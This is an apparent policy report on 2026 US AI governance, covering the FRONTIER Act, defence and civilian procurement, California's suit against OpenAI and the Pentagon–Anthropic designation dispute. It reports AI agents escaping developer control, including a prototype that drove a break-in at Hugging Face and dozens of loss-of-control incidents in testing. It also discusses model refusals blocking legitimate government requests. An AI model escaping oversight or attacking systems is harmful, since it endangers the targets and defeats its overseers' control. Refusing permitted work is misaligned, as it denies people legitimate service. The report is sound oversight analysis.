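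For an incident like the one in July, reporting duties would probably have been more useful than government attempts to break into labs. Such tests reveal little about whether an agent can get out. A duty to report the first loss of control in May might have brought in outsiders six weeks before the attack, but only if the people who saw the signs had recognised them as reportable.

### Security terms in defence contracts

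The Pentagon can demand better security as a customer, which is close to the second approach in the table. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law on defence policy, requires the Pentagon to draw up a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must cover disloyal staff, supply chain weaknesses, tampering and model theft, and give priority to the most capable systems. It is meant to extend the security programmes that defence contractors already follow. A progress report to Congress was due by June 16, 2026. The framework does not bind a lab until the Pentagon writes it into contracts.

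Contracts need no new regulator, and a supplier that breaks the terms can lose the business. But Mitch and colleagues point out that contracts bind only companies that choose to sell to the government. If the terms are too strict, a lab may decide the contracts aren't worth having.

The July break-in exposes a second gap. The model that drove it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell, so a rule about the security of purchased models might not have applied. The Pentagon could require a supplier to contain every model it trains, including those for research. That would close the gap, but the lab would have to accept military conditions on work unrelated to its military contract.

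Certification also invites box-ticking, in which a supplier collects the right documents without becoming much safer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further in criticising a federal framework that OpenAI proposed. It argues that the risk evaluations, outside audits and government purchasing conditions the framework relied on all need methods "that do not yet exist". For example, an auditor cannot certify that a lab has contained its agents without an agreed way to measure containment.

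An inspector could still check some simple things now, such as whether a test network has any route to the internet and how long staff take to respond to a planted alarm. Such exercises are harder to fake than a written policy, and mock attacks on nuclear plants work on the same principle. These checks would catch a lab that is not paying attention, though they would not show that a model is safe.

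### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Alabama had already opened an investigation into the company in August, and a coalition of 15 states had demanded more transparency from it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

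Bonta relies on two legal grounds, neither specific to AI. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta claims that OpenAI misled people about its safety. The second is public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the argument that OpenAI's conduct could endanger the public and critical infrastructure. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in May gives that claim some support.

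The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint gives only one side of the case, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. That is a better argument for a law covering every lab than for leaving OpenAI alone. The company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since July it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

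Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which would mean little to a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion.

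Such a wide range is a good reason to dislike regulation by lawsuit, because labs cannot tell in advance what the law requires of them. A judge with no special knowledge of AI may also have to design the remedy, and any order would bind only OpenAI, perhaps years after the event.

But the state can sue before Congress has agreed on anything, and without a finished standard. It can argue that OpenAI knew about a danger and did too little, as it would against a factory that leaked chemicals. Investigators can also demand documents. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, whereas METR and Redwood Research had to negotiate their access. METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent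 root cause investigations*.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

A federal statute could give investigators such access and set the same rules for every lab. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, the same week OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of companies, each with all the duties of the tier below.

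The lowest tier covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks by the time of release, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A company enters the middle tier if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. For the top tier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A government-licensed verification organisation would continuously assess these companies and have access to their unredacted records at any time.

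Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

The House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have covered some of what happened in July. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, with no minimum damage, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in and probably some of the earlier trouble. A company's risk plan must also explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. But the public report is due only when a company releases a model, so it would not have covered OpenAI's research prototype. The bill's emergency powers apply to an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious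 injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no harm on that scale, although an agent with the same abilities might if it attacked a hospital or a power company.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative, wants to add explicit guidelines on containment to the FRONTIER Act. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports his view that the bill already assumes a lot of containment work, through outside assessments, but doesn't prescribe it. Hugging Face's public policy manager, Ian Reynolds, called for better and more standardised disclosure. The two proposals would complement each other, because detailed technical rules are likely to become outdated quickly and incident reports would show regulators when to change them.

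On the worry about small labs, Representative Scott Franklin, another Republican sponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill concentrates on "the handful of companies" doing the most advanced work. The bill's thresholds support his claim, since a company that has spent less than $1 billion in three years would need neither a plan nor an audit.

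The bill also gives verifiers a reason to check models thoroughly. A verifier loses its licence if the models it has approved do not meet the required level of safety, unless it had pointed out the problem and the lab failed to fix it. But the required level is vague, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate either. The bill asks each verifier to propose its own methods, which leaves the Institute for Security and Technology's objection largely unanswered.

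Rule-making would be slow. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main regulations, and companies would have at least a year to publish their plans and hire auditors. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the regulations would be due in late August and the first plans in March 2028. A year is longer than any recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, so by the time audits began, anyone could probably download a model as capable as the best closed models were on the day of signing. The emergency powers could be used sooner, since none of the three sets of regulations due within 180 days concerns them.

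Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel matters a lot for events inside a lab, because employees may be the only people who see them. RAND's strictest approach includes such a channel, and Congress could easily add one to the bill.

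Under the override, states could no longer impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk reports, outside audits or incident reporting, and the labs would get a single set of rules. The bill is aimed at laws that California, New York and Illinois have written. But it preserves laws of general application, and California is suing OpenAI under such laws, so similar suits could probably continue.

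Subramanyam had hoped that a committee would revise and vote on the bill in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of two committees that received it. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

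## How defence and civilian agencies buy and run commercial models

Congress has not yet set security rules for every frontier lab, but federal agencies can set conditions whenever they buy a model. Since the summer of 2025 they have bought from all the best-known American labs, and their main aim has been speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) contrasts this memo with the defence policy law that Congress had just passed, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of delay against the benefits of security.

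### The 2025 awards and GenAI.mil

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop agentic workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. Albon (2025) notes in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon commits far less at the start. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reprints a notice from the same day and Pentagon office, for an agreement of equal size with a San Francisco contractor. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 on signing, or 1% of the total. The agreement was a prototype "other transaction", a type of contract exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. If the prototype succeeds,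 the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without a new competition, provided it held a competition for the prototype.

Some specialists thought the awards were made too quickly. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than these contracts allowed. Khlaaf also pointed out that the Pentagon had just halved the office that oversees operational testing, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. xAI received its award even though its Grok model had recently produced a run of racist and antisemitic comments after an update.

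Most military staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon announced in December 2025 and intended for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with only Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials had planned to add Anthropic's Claude too, but a dispute over contract terms ended that plan.

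The work is mostly routine. The military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can use it to automate repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. All three products have clearance at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for sensitive unclassified data. The clearance covers the cloud service that stores and processes the data, not the accuracy of the model's answers.

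### Running a model on a classified network

In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, running through the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The other three labs' models ran only on unclassified systems. In May the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with many more companies. DW counted seven at the signing: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that builds open models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it merged with xAI.

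A lab normally keeps a closed model on servers it controls, so it can replace the model overnight, look for misuse and close accounts. A classified network has no connection to the internet, so the lab can't do any of this in the usual way.

Using a commercial model with secret information means installing a copy of its weights in a data centre approved for such information, where a cloud company or contractor usually runs it. The government gets the right to use the model, but that right does not include owning or altering the weights. Each copy gives the lab one more place to protect, although a guarded site without an internet connection is probably safer than most of the places where the weights are already stored.

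Updates are also slower, because each new version needs a security review before someone inside the network can install it. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by perhaps three to five months, so if approval takes that long, analysts with top-secret clearance may be using models no better than those anyone can download. President Trump addressed this delay in a memorandum of June 5, 2026, which gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers.

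How much the lab can still see and control depends on the arrangement. In a March 2026 court declaration, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said the company could not read what users typed into Claude on an isolated network or switch the model off, and that any update needed the government's approval. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and had an interest in appearing unable to interfere, but his description fits how isolated networks operate. OpenAI had announced a closer role for itself that February. Its models would run only in the cloud, it would control the safety software around them, and its staff with security clearances would stay involved.

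If a lab cannot monitor how its model is used on a military network, it cannot enforce its usage policy or detect misuse like the espionage campaign of autumn 2025. It has to rely on the contract, the military's own supervision and the model's trained refusals.

The May agreements allow "lawful operational use", a version of the "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's own policy says. Such a clause can still have exceptions, such as the protections against domestic surveillance that OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their agreement in March. The agreement's earlier wording covered only "private information", which could have left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government buys from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

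### What the released contracts contain

Most of what the public knows about the wording of these deals comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by The Intercept, a news site, which obtained more than 400 pages, many with large parts blacked out. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them as paperwork from the four 2025 awards and later amendments. One contract covers OpenAI's work on classified networks, but the government had not yet produced the equivalent documents for the other companies.

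The documents describe a closer relationship than a software sale. The labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics to warfighting. All four agreements also provide for the labs and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at Cambridge, told Biddle that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how far the collaboration goes, including engineers' work on surveillance and targeting.

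The labs were also due to run exercises forecasting the risks of their own next models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". This makes some sense, because a lab sees a new model's abilities months before any customer does. But The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts the contracts' claim that labs are good at such forecasting. OpenAI's failure to foresee the Hugging Face break-in, despite the signs in May, supports Khlaaf's view. A lab that hopes to sell its next model to the Pentagon also has a reason to play down the dangers.

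### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, drew more attention than the other documents. In it, the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that declines as few requests as possible. A separate paper, which both parties signed on February 6, 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to a version with that number.

OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the phrase. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans called the document an earlier draft and said the Pentagon removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also denies that the final contract includes it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing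 the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language, so the evidence shows what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI signed.

Defence agencies have legitimate reasons to want models that refuse fewer requests. Labs train their public models to refuse questions about explosives, malware and ways to kill people because some of the people who ask are dangerous. But an officer planning how to clear a minefield has to ask such questions as part of the job, and a refusal wastes time the officer may not have. Many people would also object to a private company deciding, through a model's training, which lawful orders an elected government can use the model to carry out.

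The argument against weakening refusals is that they are one of the few safeguards left on a closed network. They could stop someone using a stolen account, a disloyal employee or a tired officer who has misread an order. A model with generally weaker refusals may also help with requests that nobody in the chain of command would approve. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, so a buyer who wants software to do part of a soldier's work should be wary of removing the nearest equivalent.

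A refusal rate is also a bad measure of what either side wants. Suppose users send 1,000 requests, of which ten are unlawful. A model that refuses only those ten has a refusal rate of 1%. So does a model that refuses ten harmless requests and carries out all the unlawful ones, while a model that refuses nothing gets the best score. A better contract would set one target for how often the model completes a list of legitimate military tasks and another for how often it declines a list of forbidden ones. Military lawyers could write both lists, which would answer the complaint that a company is deciding which tasks are allowed.

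### Civilian agencies and the one-dollar model

Civilian agencies have bought the same labs' products at much lower prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, started the OneGov programme in April 2025 to negotiate a single price for the whole government. That August, OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. xAI offered Grok in September for 42 cents for 18 months.

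Even a cheap model needs security approval before it can handle federal data. GSA's FedRAMP programme provides this approval for cloud services. An independent assessor checks each service against 323 controls at the moderate level or 410 at the high one, drawn from the NIST catalogue that the SL5 standard for labs also builds on. Agencies can then reuse the approval instead of each repeating the assessment. The process has a reputation for taking a year or more, so in 2025 GSA began a faster version that relies on automated checks, and gave AI services priority. Like the Pentagon's impact levels, FedRAMP mainly examines the service around a model rather than the quality of its answers.

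The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, covers some of that gap in its memos. Two date from April 2025. M-25-21 tells agencies to use more AI but to test and monitor it where it affects people's rights or safety. M-25-22, on purchasing, forbids suppliers to train their commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. It also tells agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier, for example with contract terms on moving their data and models elsewhere. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The purchasing rules in M-25-22 do not apply to national security systems, so they do not cover the closed networks where suppliers see least.

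In March 2026 GSA proposed going much further, with a standard AI clause for the programme through which agencies buy most commercial products. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies, and overrode the supplier's usual terms. It also covered more ordinary matters, such as ownership of government data and a ban on training with it.

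The licence would have extended the Pentagon's position to civilian contracts. A lab that wanted to sell a writing assistant to the Department of Agriculture would have had to waive its usage policy for every lawful federal use of that product. Resellers also objected that they would have been responsible for the conduct of labs they do not control. GSA extended the original two-week comment period to April 3 and left the clause out of the contract update it had been drafted for.

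### Several suppliers and the price of leaving

Officials often defend buying from many labs as a way to avoid depending on one. One told Vincent that the Pentagon was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Events in early 2026 support this policy. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the only lab whose model ran on its classified systems, it had no equivalent ready there. After the May agreements, The Next Web judged that the seven new suppliers together made Anthropic's contribution replaceable.

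The list is less varied than it looks. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply models from the best-known frontier labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly offer the cloud computing that models run on, and Nvidia makes the chips that most of them need. If several models run in one company's data centre, a failure there stops them all.

A second supplier is also useful only if the agency can switch to it. Prompts and automated workflows that staff have tuned for one model often need rebuilding for another. GenAI.mil puts the models in one portal, which makes switching easier for someone who only chats. It helps much less if an office has spent a year building custom versions of ChatGPT for its own forms.

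A company might charge a dollar for an expensive product because switching to a rival later is costly. To take invented figures, suppose an agency has 10,000 users, a rival charges $30 per user a month, and moving to the rival would cost $3.6 million in retraining, rebuilt workflows and new approvals. Spread over a two-year contract, that is $15 per user a month, so the existing supplier can charge up to $45 before the agency would save money by leaving. If the agency has kept a second supplier in regular use and switching costs only $1.2 million, the limit falls to $35. An agency is therefore better placed to bargain over the later price before its staff depend on the product.

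A low introductory price is a good deal for an agency that uses the discounted year to compare products and keeps its data portable. The risk is greater for an agency that builds its daily work around a model because it was nearly free. These prices also hurt small labs, few of which can afford to give their products away, so fewer companies may bid for government contracts later.

Contracts can also reduce dependence by giving the buyer more rights. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* discusses Pentagon guidance from August 2025 on securing the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) explains that both chambers' drafts of the next defence bill would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government share a supplier's technical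 data with another contractor for government work, but not for commercial use. A lab would probably accept this for a custom interface but would fight hard to exclude its model weights, since a competitor obtaining a copy could cost it far more than the contract is worth.

Competition among suppliers also weakens a lab that wants to keep limits on military use, because it has little bargaining power if three others will sell without them. Whether that is a benefit or a danger depends on how much one trusts the law and Congress to set the limits instead.

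### What Congress has asked for

Congress has begun to do so through the annual defence policy law. Besides the framework of security standards for suppliers, the law for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and apply it to every major system by January 2028. By then, GenAI.mil will have been running for about two years, and the labs will have replaced its original models several times.

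The law counts a system as major if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it in a year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. This threshold covers a portal for office work but could miss a model that 40 analysts use to choose targets. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. A threshold based on what a model does would be harder to write but would match the risk more closely.

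A committee of senior officials must report to Congress by January 31, 2027 on how the Pentagon will handle far more advanced AI. The committee has no budget or staff of its own. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April 1 deadline.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose their security measures, who can access their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have 72 hours to report an incident such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour once they knew it was material. Every 90 days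 they would have to certify that their information was still complete and correct.

These duties would reach inside a lab faster than the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits, and Banks and Gillibrand need only the Pentagon's suppliers to accept them, not the whole industry. The $100 million threshold is a weak point because its reach depends on how a contract's value is counted. All four 2025 awards pass it if the ceiling counts, but an agreement with $2 million committed does not if actual spending counts. A lab that supplied its model for a dollar might be exempt altogether, even if three million people used it. The regulations would also take up to 180 days to write. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse unless it passes by early January 2027, either alone or as part of another law.

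Both chambers of Congress addressed autonomous weapons in their summer drafts of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The House draft would have given the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify the human commander responsible for each use of force, while the Senate committee wrote much more detailed rules. The drafts also had provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon and on competition in AI purchasing. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress to put robust safeguards into the final version.

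Negotiators from the two chambers released their joint text of the annual defence bill on December 8, 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it before it became law. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) provides for a pilot of automated tools to manage data security in AI systems. Such tools typically search for sensitive data, check who can reach it and flag unsafe settings. They could help the Pentagon notice that an AI assistant has access to files its users should not see, but they would not help it judge whether the lab that built the assistant can protect its weights from foreign spies.

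## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

The Pentagon signed up so many suppliers in May 2026 because it had broken with Anthropic in late February. Anthropic was then the only company whose frontier model ran on the Pentagon's classified networks. The break came after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Rather than let the contract run out, the government declared Anthropic a danger to national security under two laws on supply-chain security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

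### Two exceptions to "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes in detail how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon knew these terms when it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

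In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this general policy in his January 9 strategy memo, where he wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. An agency may lawfully buy location records, for example, but only a machine can turn millions of them into a profile of everyone in a city. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to operate them safely, and a mistake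 could kill people.

The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who decides how the military can use AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes the Pentagon's position as being that the military, not a private company, must judge which functions are safe for its AI tools.

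Two incidents made that question more concrete. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Later, during a military operation overseas, an Anthropic executive spoke to a software contractor and questioned the use of Claude. The government's evidence does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use. Even so, an officer who hears that a supplier is asking questions during an operation has some reason to worry.

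### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but added that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use even though the second treats it as essential.

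Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped any cloud company that served the military from renting computers to Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose it.

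Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The General Services Administration took Claude off its shared AI service, the Treasury stopped using it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to adopt it.

Michael's four-page risk memo is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September.

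Anthropic estimated that the orders, if they took full effect, would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company filed two lawsuits on March 9.

The government narrowed its position in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers accepted that one of the designations did not stop defence contractors from using Claude in their other work. Contractors could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

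### Two laws with different wording

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth used two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts. Under both statutes, the Pentagon must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The table shows where the statutes differ.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
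|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence policy law for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | None, but the Pentagon must explain itself to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which an urgent security need can delay |
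| Who hears the challenge | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on August 27 | The court upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on September 25 |

Neither court has to follow the other, so both rulings can stand. The government had appealed Lin's March preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

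### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

The law that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin read this as covering secret tampering, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. She reasoned that if hard bargaining could make a company an adversary, the law would barely restrict the Pentagon.

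She also found that the government's main technical fear was unfounded. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's sworn evidence that it has no such control over a model on the military's networks. Michael was still warning of a shutdown on March 17, but by March 24 he was writing instead about the risk that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

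The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the statute requires them to.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had denounced its "arrogance". Lin also doubted that officials saw the company as a saboteur, because they kept negotiating with it after the designation and later discussed working with it on its Mythos model.

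Lin sided with Anthropic on some points, but she rejected its claim that the president's order breached the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, although it called the questions "novel and difficult", as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court decided mainly by weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explains that, as a result, contractors could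 do business with both Anthropic and the military, but could not use Claude on the military contracts that the surviving designation covered.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The court had to decide whether Anthropic might "manipulate" its product, but not whether Anthropic was an adversary, because the 2018 law refers to "any person". According to Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. In everyday English, manipulating something can mean controlling it skilfully. On a reading that broad, a supplier manipulates its product when it builds in a refusal that the customer does not want.

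Under the majority's interpretation, the supplier's motive doesn't matter, because a saboteur and a company with sincere moral objections can both leave a commander with a tool that does not work. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic admits training restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. In one known case, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Katsas added that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

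Updates make this concern harder to dismiss. In April the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models, or updates to them, before or after delivery. The evidence before Lin covered only models already in use. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so each update is a newly trained model, and Anthropic decides how to train it. The Pentagon might therefore receive new restrictions with every version, even if nobody at Anthropic can change the one already in use.

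Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it. Testing protects well against common faults but poorly against rare ones. If a new version refuses one legitimate request in 10,000, testers who try 5,000 requests have about a 61% chance of seeing no refusals (0.9999 to the power of 5,000). The same is true of every lab's models, however, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks would justify excluding all of Anthropic's competitors too, since Anthropic differs from them only in its declared wish to limit military use.

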